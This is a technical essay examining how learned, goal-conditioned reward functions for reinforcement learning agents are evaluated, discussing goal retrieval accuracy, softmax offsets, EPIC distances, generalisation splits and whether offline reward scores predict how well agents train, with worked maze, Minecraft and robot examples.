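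With 0.99, the best policy is still to go to the blue room, but an agent may never learn it. Suppose the agent has found that staying in the hallway gives reward, and that it takes a random action 10% of the time. With four actions, it takes an exploratory step in any given direction 2.5% of the time, so the probability of ten such steps in a row is about 10⁻¹⁶. Whenever the agent isn't exploring, it heads back to the reward it has already found. Better exploration can fix this. Starting some episodes near the room also helps, and the 2017 training started the agent in random places.

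The hand-sign failure could have been of either kind. Edwards and colleagues' heat map has its highest values in the correct room, but the same is true of the example above at both discount factors, so the map can't show which kind it was. In a small maze, a program can determine this by computing the best policy directly from the rewards and the layout. If that policy goes to the room and the trained agent doesn't, the optimum hasn't moved and the failure came from the learning.

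### Rewards that never rise above zero

Edwards and colleagues thought that their state-encoding reward avoided this problem because it was never above 0. We can test this by subtracting 1 from every reward in the example. The reward is then −0.3 in the hallway cell, −1 for each of the ten steps between it and the blue room, and 0 in the blue room.

| Discount factor γ | Staying | Going | Advantage of going |
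| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, original rewards | 7 | 3.49 | −3.51 |
| 0.9, minus 1 | −3 | −6.51 | −3.51 |
| 0.99, original rewards | 70 | 90.4 | 20.4 |
| 0.99, minus 1 | −30 | −9.6 | 20.4 |

The advantage is the same in each pair of rows, because subtracting 1 is a constant shift and the episode length is fixed. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 still does best to stay in the hallway, but now it does so to avoid losses. The argument fails as a claim about the best policy in the 2017 maze.

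Negative rewards may still have helped the agent to learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial Q estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and adding 100 to every initial estimate. No policy can earn more than 100 here, so an agent trained on the lowered rewards with estimates starting at 0 would overestimate every action it has not tried, and would leave the hallway to try them. The equivalence is exact when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, but it is only a rough guide for a neural network like the one used in 2017.

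The sign of the rewards changes the best policy when episodes end at the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that learn such tasks from rewards given by people. People tend to give positive rewards, and with a high discount factor this led to "positive circuits", where an agent collects more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task. In the hallway example, a high discount factor helps instead, because the episode continues and the agent keeps collecting reward in the blue room.

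### Paying for the probability of the goal

One way to remove h(s) is to compare the goals before paying the reward. A softmax turns the rewards in a row into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(g | s) = exp(R(s, g)) / [exp(R(s, g₁)) + … + exp(R(s, gₙ))].

Adding h(s) to every reward multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(h(s)), so the probability stays the same.

In an invented example with two candidate commands, a hallway cell gets a reward of 1.7 for "blue" and 1.6 for "yellow", while the blue room gets 1.0 and 0.2. The raw reward for "blue" is higher in the hallway than in the room. The softmax value for "blue" is lower in the hallway, at 0.52 against 0.69, because the hallway's reward is almost as high for "yellow" as for "blue".

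MineCLIP, the Minecraft reward, works this way. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, had the model compare the video with the agent's instruction and with several wrong ones, such as "milk a cow" when the task was to shear a sheep. For N instructions in all, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0),

where P is the probability of the right instruction and 1/N is what guessing would give. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses 31 wrong instructions, so the agent earns nothing until the probability exceeds 1/32, or about 0.03.

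The softmax leaves the order within each row unchanged, so the raw and repaired rewards have the same GRA, and the score can't show whether a reward has been repaired.

With only two candidates, the softmax does make GRA more informative about agents. If GRA is 1, every state that fulfils the blue goal gets a probability above 0.5 for "blue", and every state that fulfils the yellow goal gets less than 0.5, so the test states are also in the right order. With three candidates, this is no longer guaranteed. The blue room might get 0.40 for "blue" and 0.30 for each of the others, while the yellow room gets 0.45 for "blue", 0.50 for "yellow" and 0.05 for "green". GRA counts both rooms as correct, but the yellow room gets the higher reward under the command for blue. With any number of candidates, GRA doesn't restrict the probabilities in the hallways.

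### What the softmax costs

A softmax over goals discards information about how well a state fits any of them. A picture unlike any room might get rewards of −3 for "blue" and −5 for "yellow". The softmax turns these into a score of 0.88 for "blue", higher than the 0.69 it gives the blue room. The raw reward would have correctly ranked the blue room above the picture.

It also makes k(g) matter. In the two-candidate example, raising every reward for "yellow" by 2 lowers the probability of "blue" to 0.23 in the blue room and 0.13 in the hallway. Both are below 1/2, so MineCLIP's formula would give zero reward in both places.

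The candidate set becomes part of the reward as well. Two instructions with the same meaning share the probability, so neither can get more than about 0.5 even when the robot has done exactly as asked. The program also needs a reward for every candidate at every step. This takes little compute with separate encoders, but a joint model as fast as the one Wu and colleagues timed would take about 12 seconds to score each step against 32 instructions.

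Warde-Farley and colleagues trained the reward network in their system, DISCERN, with a softmax, but they did not use the softmax probability as the reward. The goal in DISCERN is an image the agent has seen before. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and the reward network then has to pick out the goal from a group of decoys using only the agent's final state. For the reward, they used the cosine similarity between the final state and the goal, with negative values set to zero. They found that this worked better than the natural choice, the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true goal. The cosine similarity stays between 0 and 1, and it is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which decoys are drawn.

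The noise can be large. With one decoy, DISCERN multiplies the similarities by 2 before the softmax. If the final state has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.1 to the decoy, the goal's probability is 0.83. If the decoy looks much like the goal, and the final state's similarity to it is 0.85, the goal's probability is only 0.52, although the agent has done equally well.

DISCERN could do without the softmax partly because its design has two safeguards that the 2017 maze lacked. States and goals are the same kind of picture and go through the same encoder, so the goal picture has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, and no other state can exceed that. The agent also receives a reward only at the last step, so it gains nothing by lingering on the way.

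### Rewarding the change

Fan and colleagues found another fault when the target was a stationary object, such as a portal. With the raw probability as the reward, an agent could learn to stare at the object without approaching it. They instead used the change in probability from one step to the next, Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, as the reward, so the agent gets no reward for staring.

This looks like a cure for a moved optimum, but it mostly isn't one. The change can be written as

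Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ = (1 − γ)Pₜ + [γPₜ − Pₜ₋₁].

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping with the probability as the potential. The rest is the raw probability, scaled down. The two rewards therefore have the same best policies in a long episode of fixed length. In the hallway example with a discount factor of 0.9, rewarding the change in probability gives 0 for staying and −0.35 for going, so staying is still better.

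Fan and colleagues reported that the new reward worked better for objects that stay still. In episodes of fixed length, the improvement must have come almost entirely from easier learning. If reaching the object ends the episode, rewarding the change in score also keeps the agent from losing future rewards by finishing, because its total is the same as if it had stayed in the final state forever.

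### The same gap in contrastive training

Many current systems learn their scores with InfoNCE, a loss that trains a network to pick an input's true partner out of a batch. It takes a softmax over the scores and penalises a low probability for the true partner. The softmax cancels h(s), so the loss can't determine h(s) either. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) states that, in general, the best possible score is a particular log probability plus any function of one of the two inputs.

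Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem in a system that uses the score to choose actions. Each row of their table is a state together with an action, and each column is a state the agent might reach later. The best score under InfoNCE is

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a)/p(g)] − log c(s, a),

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of reaching g later and c(s, a) is arbitrary. The agent picks the action with the highest score for its goal. Because c can differ between actions, that action needn't be the one most likely to reach the goal.

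They describe two remedies. One adds a penalty to InfoNCE that keeps c(s, a) close to 1. The other replaces InfoNCE with a loss that classifies each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Adding an offset to a pair's score then changes the prediction for that pair, so the best score has no free offset. Both remedies act on the pairs in the training data, so they can fix the offset in a hallway only if the data include hallways.

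Sometimes the offset contains information the agent needs. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on tasks where a fall or collision ends the episode. One action may lead to the goal and a long safe run, and another to the goal and an immediate fall. If training depends only on which states the robot reached before failing, the two actions can get similar scores. Those scores omit what Li and colleagues call the survival mass, which is 1 − γᴸ for a run that fails after L further steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the survival mass is 0.18 for a run of 20 steps and 0.99 for one of 500.

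The survival mass depends on the state and action but not on the goal, so any softmax over goals cancels it. Li and colleagues train a second network to estimate the survival mass and add the logarithm of that estimate to the score. In twelve tasks, this kept the robot at its goal for at least as long as the earlier method did, and for much longer in nine of them. So a term that a softmax cancels isn't necessarily an error.

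### Tests that compare states

Goal-to-state retrieval is the simplest check, because it uses the same score table as GRA. The tester can add rows for hallway states. These fulfil no goal, so GRA can't use them, but they can serve as distractors when states are compared under one goal. If a hallway state scores 1.7 under "blue" and the blue room scores 1.0, that counts as an error. The test still ignores how far apart the scores are. In the ten-step example, the reward passes because the blue room scores 1 and the hallway 0.7, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the best policy is to stay in the hallway.

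Another test takes two moments from robot runs and checks whether the learned reward puts them in the same order as the true reward. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues ran this test in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025), using 10,000 pairs for each of three simulated tasks kept out of training. They trained the same model with several losses. One simple loss only requires a later frame of a successful run to score higher than an earlier one under the same instruction. The model trained with it ordered 68.9% of pairs correctly. With a more complicated loss that includes InfoNCE, the model got 52.1% right, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The simple loss directly trains the comparison between states that the test measures, which probably explains much of its lead.

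Value-order correlation needs no true reward, because it assumes that a successful run gets steadily closer to its goal. It is the rank correlation between the frames' order in time and their rewards, and it ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (a perfect match). For example, if five frames get rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, only the second and third are out of order, and the correlation is 0.9.

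The two tests can disagree. On opening a door, Roy and colleagues' simple loss ordered 65% of pairs correctly but had a value-order correlation of only 0.07, with scores averaged over three camera views. On opening a drawer, the figures were 67% and 0.90. The pairs came from random and clumsy runs, while the correlation came from expert runs, so neither result predicts the other.

Value-order correlation has the opposite fault to GRA, because a reward function can score well on it while ignoring the goal. One that counts frames gets a perfect 1 on every successful run under any instruction. Its rewards don't depend on the instruction, so they are equal within a row, and its GRA is at chance if ties are broken at random. On the successful robot runs that Chen and colleagues collected, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B and Robometer had nearly equal value-order correlations, 0.864 and 0.858. But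 TOPReward's diagonal mass in the table of videos against instructions was about two and a half times Robometer's, though that gap may partly reflect the scale of the rewards.

A tester can also compare the reward with a measurable sign of progress. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, noticed that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, however far away. They recorded 5,000 steps of an agent hunting a cow and compared the reward with the size of the cow on the screen, which grows as the agent approaches. The correlation was 0.62 for MineCLIP and 0.81 for a model they had trained to take size into account. This test suits tasks that depend on getting close to something, but it wouldn't show whether the agent then did the right thing.

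### Distances between reward functions

Where a true reward is available, reward distances use the size of the differences between states as well as their order. EPIC, Gleave and colleagues' measure, first puts both reward functions into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the results over a sample of moves and reports

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

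which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

If the rewards depend only on the state the agent enters, the standard form subtracts an average, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two rewards across states. EPIC then compares the rewards down a column of the score table. Adding k(g) to a reward leaves EPIC unchanged, while adding h(s) usually changes it, the reverse of GRA.

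In the hallway example, the learned reward is 0.7 in the hallway cell, 0 in the ten cells between and 1 in the blue room. The true reward is 1 in the blue room and 0 elsewhere. If all twelve cells are equally common in the sample, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.80 and the EPIC distance is 0.31, so EPIC detects the fault that GRA misses. But the distance is 0.31 whether the discount factor is 0.9 or 0.99, although the best policy under the learned reward stays in the hallway at 0.9 and goes to the blue room at 0.99.

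EPIC's standard form also uses rewards for jumps between randomly paired states. No agent could make many of these jumps, and a learned reward may give meaningless values for them. DARD, the distance introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, uses a model of the environment to limit the comparison to moves that are close to possible. STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues published in 2023, also takes the environment into account. Its distances give upper and lower bounds on the most return an agent could lose by optimising one reward function when the other is the true one.

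All three distances need a true reward, which is usually unavailable. But Edwards and colleagues had a standard reward for the 2017 maze, so a distance computed over every cell would have measured how much the hallway rewards in their heat map differed from it.

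## What a high score shows about new goals

Edwards and colleagues proposed GRA as a measure of both a reward's accuracy and how well it generalises to multiple goal specifications. They took the maze scores as evidence that their reward worked for "new, unseen, goals". Whether the scores support this depends on what was kept out of training. A reward that works on new pictures of a familiar room may still fail on a new speaker or a new colour.

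### What can be new

Each kind of novelty needs its own way of splitting the data:

| What is new | Example | What to leave out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States for known goals | A new maze with the agent in the blue room | Some states for every goal |
| Examples of a known specification | Another person saying "Go to the blue room" | All recordings by some speakers |
| Goals built from known parts | A new song made of familiar notes | Some combinations, while each part stays in training |
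| Goals with new parts | A red room, when training had only green, blue and yellow | Every pair that contains the part |
| Wording | "Head for the blue room" | Some phrasings of every goal |
| Kind of specification | Written commands, when training used speech | Every specification of that kind |
| Environment or robot | A maze drawn in another style, or a robot with two arms | Every pair from that environment or robot |

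Testers often shuffle all the matched pairs and set some aside for testing. With only a few goals, every goal then appears in both training and test, so the split tests new states but not new goals. It may not test new examples of the specification either. Suppose a program pairs maze pictures with photographs from a fixed collection of hand signs. A test pair can then be new even though its photograph appeared hundreds of times in training with other mazes.

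Changing one thing at a time also helps. If a reward fails on a written command for a red room in an unfamiliar style of maze, the result doesn't show whether the colour, the written command or the maze style caused the failure.

### What the 2017 test covered

The maze test covered only new examples of the three familiar colours. Each colour had only one voice recording, which was needed for training, so the test couldn't measure how the reward function would handle another speaker. For the hand signs, Edwards and colleagues don't say whether the test photographs had also appeared in training.

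A test on a new colour would add red rooms and a recording of "Go to the red room". A network trained from scratch on green, blue and yellow would have no basis for matching them, because the sound of a colour's name is unrelated to how the colour looks. An encoder trained on captioned pictures might match them, since its training data would have included the word "red".

Even the network trained from scratch could get the right answer by elimination. If a picture of a red room gets negative rewards for the three familiar commands and a reward near 0 for the unfamiliar one, "red" has the highest reward and is chosen. Adding two new colours, such as red and purple, prevents this, because the reward function must then distinguish between the two new commands.

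The music test had more possible goals, nearly ten million songs, so few test songs can have appeared in training. Even with 100,000 different training songs, only about 1% of the test songs would be repeats if every song were equally likely. The scores of 0.904 and 0.888 therefore show that the rewards worked on new goals. But every song was made from the same seven keys and two note lengths, so these goals were new combinations of familiar notes.

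Testing a new note would take a different split, such as training only on songs without the note g (about 32% of all songs) and testing on songs that contain it. It is more reasonable to expect a network to handle a new note than to match a new colour to its name, since a higher note sits higher both on the staff and in the spectrogram. The 2017 scores don't show whether the networks had learned this relation or fourteen separate patterns.

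The test didn't cover new kinds of goal specification, because each kind had its own reward function. The speech reward function's score of 0.986 therefore doesn't show how that function would treat a written command.

### Averages over pairs and over goals

The guitar score's standard error of about 0.004 describes only how much the score would typically vary if someone drew another 5,000 pairs in the same way. In the maze, even a million more pairs would only add pictures of the same three colours, so they would reveal little about a fourth colour.

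Recognising three new goals is only weak evidence that a reward will recognise others. Suppose a tester picks three new goals at random from a large family, and the reward recognises all three. If it fails on a share p of the family, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³. That probability drops below 5% only when p exceeds 0.63, so the test can't rule out that the reward fails on more than half of the family. If the reward recognises all of 17 goals, the limit is 0.16, and with 500 it is 0.006. The maze test is even weaker evidence about new goals, because its three colours weren't new.

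Because GRA is an average, it can also be high when the reward fails completely on one goal. With 51 equally common goals, a reward that always identifies 50 of them and never identifies the other has a GRA of 0.98.

In the music test, the average score could hide failure on shorter songs. If all songs were equally likely, only about 8% had six notes or fewer, because 49 of the 56 ways to fill a bar use two half notes. A reward that failed on all of these shorter songs could still score 0.92, more than the guitar reward's 0.904. Both of the songs used to train agents were in this group. If the program instead chose between a whole note and two half notes with equal probability, about 69% of songs had six notes or fewer, and the score would mostly reflect these shorter songs. Edwards and colleagues don't specify how the program chose, but a separate score for each number of notes would have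 shown whether the reward failed on shorter songs.

Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning*, found that pooled scores hid large differences between goals. Their agent was a simulated robot arm that could use two sticks to pick up two objects. After each episode, a program described what the arm had achieved, choosing from 51 sentences such as "Grasp the magnetic stick". From these descriptions, the agent learned a reward function that gives 1 if a state fulfils a goal and 0 if it doesn't.

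Lair and colleagues measured the precision of this reward (the share of its 1s that were correct) and its recall (the share of real successes that got a 1). Both looked almost perfect from the start when pooled over all the goals discovered so far, but the per-goal averages took around 80,000 episodes to reach that level.

The pooled data contained the same proportion of examples for every goal, but a pooled score can still be high when the reward fails on some goals, because goals differ in how many of their examples are successes. Suppose an easy goal has 95 successes in 100 examples and a hard goal has 5. A reward that detects every success for the easy goal and none for the hard one detects 95 of the 100 successes, so its pooled recall is 0.95, but its average recall over the two goals is 0.5. The test used only goals the agent had already discovered, so even known goals can differ this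 much.

Testers should therefore report GRA for each goal as well as overall. This takes no extra computation, because the score table already contains the needed data, but each goal needs enough test states. If 5,000 test states cover 500 songs, each song has only ten, so the standard error of a score of 0.9 is nearly 0.1 and some songs will look bad by chance. In that case it is better to score groups, such as all the songs that contain a certain note.

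### Tests on unseen tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND, their reward function for robot videos, on 17 simulated tasks left out of training. Its value-order correlation, which measures how consistently reward rises over time in successful videos, was 1.00 on the 20 training tasks and 0.79 on the unseen ones. The best competing reward function reached 0.62 on the unseen tasks.

Each of the 17 test tasks shared some characteristic with a training task. For example, training included opening a door and closing a drawer, and the test included closing a door. So the result is mainly evidence about how well the learned reward function handles new combinations of known parts.

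The two sets contain different tasks, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.79 is only a rough measure of the effect of novelty. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of ReWiND only on videos of real robots, so all 37 simulated tasks were new to it. Its correlation was 0.55 on the 20 tasks and 0.77 on the 17. The 17 seem easier, which suggests that the effect of novelty is larger than the drop.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the network the position of every frame in the video, the correlation on unseen tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the correlation for ranking failures, near misses and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The researchers suspect the network had learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input, much as a reward that counts frames would.

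ReWiND's correlation was 0.91 on five unseen tasks, tested on a real robot that was also used in training. Zhang and colleagues describe these tasks as unrelated to the 15 training tasks, but some were probably similar, because the 20 tasks they recorded include opening a green bin, a blue bin and a red bin.

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, tested a new task separately from new wording. They trained a reward function to rank states in 24 simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and closing a door, and measured how often it put two states in the right order. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about what guessing would give, when the task was closing a drawer, which was not among the training tasks.

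They attribute the fall to the simulator's own reward for closing a drawer, which is mostly all or nothing. That reward stays near zero throughout most random runs, while the learned reward keeps changing. On expert runs, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. Training a second reward with drawer closing included would show how much of the fall came from the task being new. But drawer closing is only one new task, so this comparison wouldn't show how the reward handles others.

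### New wording

Paraphrasing the instructions lowered the accuracy of Krack and colleagues' reward by only 0.002. This isn't surprising, because training included several phrasings of each task, and the sentence encoder came from a language model that represented similar sentences in similar ways.

For ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues wrote three more instructions for each evaluation task, such as "shut the door" for "close the door". The average correlation was 0.74, but this test combined new wording with new tasks. The correlation was 0.52 when training left out the extra instructions written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the results varied between phrasings, which is informative only alongside the correlation. For example, RoboCLIP, an earlier reward, showed no variation to two decimal places, but its correlation was 0.00.

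In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) found that a reward can depend on whether the goal is phrased as an action, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", or as an end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". Some of the rewards they tested use a vision-language model to describe the picture, then measure how similar the description is to the goal. With action-phrased goals, the model repeated the goal's language even when the robot had made no progress, which inflated the similarity.

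*Reward-Zero* doesn't report how large the inflation was. Its benchmark contains only 24 frames from six episodes. All the goals describe end states, so the scores cover only wording that avoids the inflation.

In a GRA test, inflation like this can act as the goal offset k(g). If one candidate describes an action and the others describe end states, the action may get the largest reward even in rows where it is wrong. If all the candidates describe actions, every reward may rise and the correct goal may no longer stand out. A tester can check for this by scoring the same states with each goal written both as an action and as an end state.

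### New objects, scenes and robots

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) attributes failures in new environments to spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany success in the training data but are unrelated to the goal. Suppose the blue room were always in the top left corner of the training mazes. A reward could then respond to the position instead of the colour. If the same program generated the test mazes, they would have the same pattern, so GRA would stay high.

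*GIFT* uses a language model to infer what people intended from the behaviour they preferred and the behaviour they rejected. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, it outperformed methods based on visual or semantic similarity. These tasks test goals with new parts, which the 2017 experiments did not.

*RoboScape-R* (2025) compared four rewards on only one successful run in a new scene. A rule that used the simulator's physical state worked well, as did a reward from a world model, which is a network that predicts how a scene will change. A reward based on embeddings did worse, and a reward model with no training on the new scene did worst.

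ReWiND shows why such a test should include failed runs. The simulator was a new environment for the version trained only on real-robot videos. On successful videos of the 17 tasks, that version's correlation with time was 0.77, close to the full version's 0.79. But when it had to rank failures, near misses and successes, its correlation was 0.18, against 0.82 for the full version.

*RoboReward* covers many robots, but they weren't new to its own models, because all 23 collections of robot videos in the test also supplied training examples. The paper splits the data by the text of the task description, so no original description appears in both training and test. A test goal may still have appeared in training, because two descriptions can state the same goal in different words.

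Even so, the results differ widely between collections. The larger of the two models had an average error of 0.665 on the five-point progress scale, but its error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a set in which two arms handle a towel. The type of robot doesn't fully explain this, since errors range from 0.396 to 1.200 across the ten collections that use Franka arms. The average error was similar for the five collections that show the robot's own view (0.69) and the 17 that show an outside view (0.65). The collections also differ in their tasks and scenes, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

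The model with the best average can also be a poor choice for a particular setting. *RoboReward* had the best average, but on a collection of household tasks such as making coffee, its error was 1.200, compared with 0.167 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came ninth overall. For someone choosing a reward for that setting, the score on that collection is a better guide than the average.

To test whether a reward works on a new robot, a researcher would have to leave every video of that robot out of training. Repeating this with each robot in turn would show how much the result depends on which robot is left out.

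### States that no held-out set contains

An agent in training produces its own states rather than drawing them from a fixed held-out set. Krack and colleagues point out that rewards learned from demonstrations are defined only around the states in those demonstrations, while an untrained policy may behave very differently from an expert. Their training data included both random and expert runs, but the learned reward still ordered states much less reliably in the random runs, where true rewards differ less.

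The states also change as the agent learns. Lair and colleagues therefore tested their reward on states that the agent had recently reached and that hadn't yet been used to train the reward. This keeps the test up to date, but someone has to label the new states, and the test can find a mistake in the reward only after the agent has reached a state where it occurs. By then, the agent may already have learned from the mistaken reward.

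## Whether a higher score means a better-trained agent

The computation GRA saves is worthwhile only if rewards with higher scores tend to train better agents. Edwards and colleagues expected this, but they tested only eight combinations of reward and goal, including the hand-sign reward that scored 0.98 but failed to get an agent to the blue room. Later studies have compared other scores that take little computation with how well the trained agents perform. Their findings apply to GRA only to the extent that those scores resemble it.

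### Larger models, better rewards, better agents

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) reports an encouraging result with a reward that makes the same comparison as GRA. The reward used CLIP, a family of models with one encoder for images and another for text. At each step, the program computed the cosine similarity between the agent's view and several written goals, including the agent's own, then used a softmax to turn these similarities into probabilities. The agent received a reward of 1 if its own goal's probability exceeded a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5 or more, a reward of 1 means the agent's goal had the highest similarity of all the candidates.

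They first tested these rewards on a fixed set of recordings from Playhouse, a simulated home where agents find, lift and move objects. As the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the trade-off between precision and recall improved. They then trained agents on the rewards alone, and the more accurate rewards produced agents with higher true returns on goals kept out of training. The true return rose with the learned return throughout training.

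This supports GRA less directly than it seems to. The recordings included the steps on the way to a goal, so the test, unlike GRA, penalised a reward function that gave reward too early. The episode ended as soon as the agent received a reward of 1, so an agent couldn't build up reward by lingering in a hallway. Larger models in one family also tend to be better at most things, so many scores would have risen along with the agents' performance.

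Even a score that improves steadily may not show when training will start to work. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, using four sizes of CLIP as the reward. They measured the EPIC distance between each reward and a person's labels of which states showed kneeling. The distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, but the success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The distance didn't predict this jump, even though EPIC, like training, compares states under one goal.

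With the largest model, the robot learned five of eight poses perfectly but never learned to cross its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. If so, GRA could have predicted the failure, provided that "standing" was among the candidates. The robot also failed to stand on one leg. The researchers think its round simulated feet may make this impossible, and no test of the reward would reveal a physical limit like that.

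For robot arms, *RoboReward* reports a strong positive correlation between a reward's accuracy on held-out runs and the performance of policies trained on it in simulation. *Robometer* (2026) found that improvements in its reward model's offline scores carried over to training on two simulated tasks, where agents learned faster from the full model than from simplified versions. Agents eventually master both tasks from a simple reward for success, so the experiment tested how fast they learned rather than whether they could learn at all.

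### A weak reward and a small gain

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that its reward models were least accurate on a group of tasks where training helped relatively little. The study trained robot policies inside a world model, which generated video of what each action would do. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The tasks were in four groups of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

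The judge was tested on about 10,000 attempts per group from the ordinary simulator, where the true outcome was known. On the Object tasks, it detected 91.8% of the successes, and 90.6% of the attempts it labeled successful were correct. On the Goal tasks, these figures were 24.5% and 61.1%. Robometer did even worse on Goal, at 8.9% and 27.5%.

The table shows how many percentage points training added to the success rate. The first four rows use Qwen3-VL's judgements with different world models, and the last uses the true reward in the ordinary simulator.

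| Where the policy trained | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model with no data from these tasks | 11.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| Same, plus 10 demonstrations per group | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| Same, plus 500 attempts per group instead | 27.4 | 33.4 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Separate model built from 2,500 attempts per group | 27.0 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary simulator, true reward, about 2,500 attempts | 14.2 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 2.2 |

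Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains on Goal to the poor learned reward. But Goal had the smallest gain with only two of the four world models. In the first row, Object gained almost nothing despite an accurate learned reward, because the generated video was poor. Even the true reward added only 13.0 points on Goal, so the tasks may explain part of the result.

Comparing the two judges on the same tasks is more informative, and the more accurate judge produced the better policy in three of four cases. On Object, Robometer was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-VL and produced larger gains with both world models. On Goal, Robometer was much less accurate, yet it added more with one world model (9.6 points, against 4.6 for Qwen3-VL). It added less with the other (1.0 against 6.0). These comparisons leave out an extra step that discarded unreliable videos.

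### Three kinds of reward on the same robot tasks

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL into three reward models, which let them compare changes in an offline score with changes in the trained policy:

| What the reward judges | Offline score, before → after fine-tuning | Policy's success, before → after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two images is closer to the goal | Rank correlation 0.257 → 0.296 | 53.3% → 56.6% |
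| How far the task has progressed | Average error 0.378 → 0.302 | 54.4% → 58.9% |
| Whether the task is complete | Accuracy 69.2% → 69.4% | 57.6% → 57.0% |

The policies improved for the two rewards whose offline scores clearly improved, but not for the third. This is encouraging, but each success rate comes from a single trained policy, and repeating the training might change the rates by as much as they differ in the table.

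The same experiments also include a less favourable comparison, in which the reward with the higher score trained the worse policy. TOPReward had a much higher diagonal mass than Robometer in Chen and colleagues' table of videos against instructions, which resembles a GRA test. But when Wu and colleagues trained a policy on each, the one trained on Robometer succeeded 57.4% of the time and the one trained on TOPReward 51.1%, which was below the 55.6% it started from. However, the tasks were different, each reward had only one training run, and diagonal mass isn't the same as GRA.

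### Better retrieval and worse milking in Minecraft

Jiang and colleagues compared reward functions that differed only in their training data, measuring the retrieval accuracy of each and using it to train agents. They trained the MineCLIP network separately on three sets of narrated Minecraft videos. The first was a random sample. For the second, they cleaned up the narration and kept clips in which the video as a whole matched the words. For the third, they also favoured clips in which the object mentioned, such as a cow, looked large on the screen.

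The table gives Recall@1 and success rates in per cent, with standard errors over four training runs. GRA uses the video-to-text direction of retrieval.

| Training videos | Video given, find the text | Text given, find the video | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 11.1 | 11.6 | 81.7 ± 1.0 | 68.5 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.6 |
| Whole-video filter | 12.7 | 14.1 | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 73.6 ± 1.5 | 12.1 ± 12.0 |
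| Both filters | 12.4 | 13.1 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 |

The whole-video filter gave the best retrieval in both directions. But adding the second filter gave better agents for milking and hunting, though not for shearing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that matching videos with text is not quite the same objective as providing a good reward.

These results are at best weak evidence that a higher score means a better-trained agent. Jiang and colleagues set aside about 4,000 pairs for testing retrieval, so the gap between 12.7 and 12.4 amounts to about 12 videos and could easily be due to chance. Recall@10 shows a clearer gap, 37.9 against 35.3. The hunting results vary so much between runs that their order means little, and the shearing difference is also small compared with its error. Only the milking difference is more than twice its standard error. Jiang and colleagues also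 chose the networks for the retrieval test by their Recall@1 and those for the main experiments by how well the agents did, so the retrieval score and agent results in the same row may come from different versions of a network.

The random sample gave the worst retrieval and the worst agents for shearing and hunting, as one would expect if retrieval accuracy predicted how well agents train. So the scores may be good enough to reject a poor set of videos but not to choose between two decent ones.

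Jiang and colleagues then deliberately gave up some matching accuracy to make the network score distant targets lower. When the target looked small in a video, they sometimes swapped the video for a random one during training. With the same videos as before, success at hunting cows rose from 17.3% to 39.8%, and the average also rose for sheep, pigs and chickens. This training should make the network worse at matching text with videos of faraway animals, but its reward is more useful because it rises as the agent gets closer.

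### How a robot learned to open the wrong drawer

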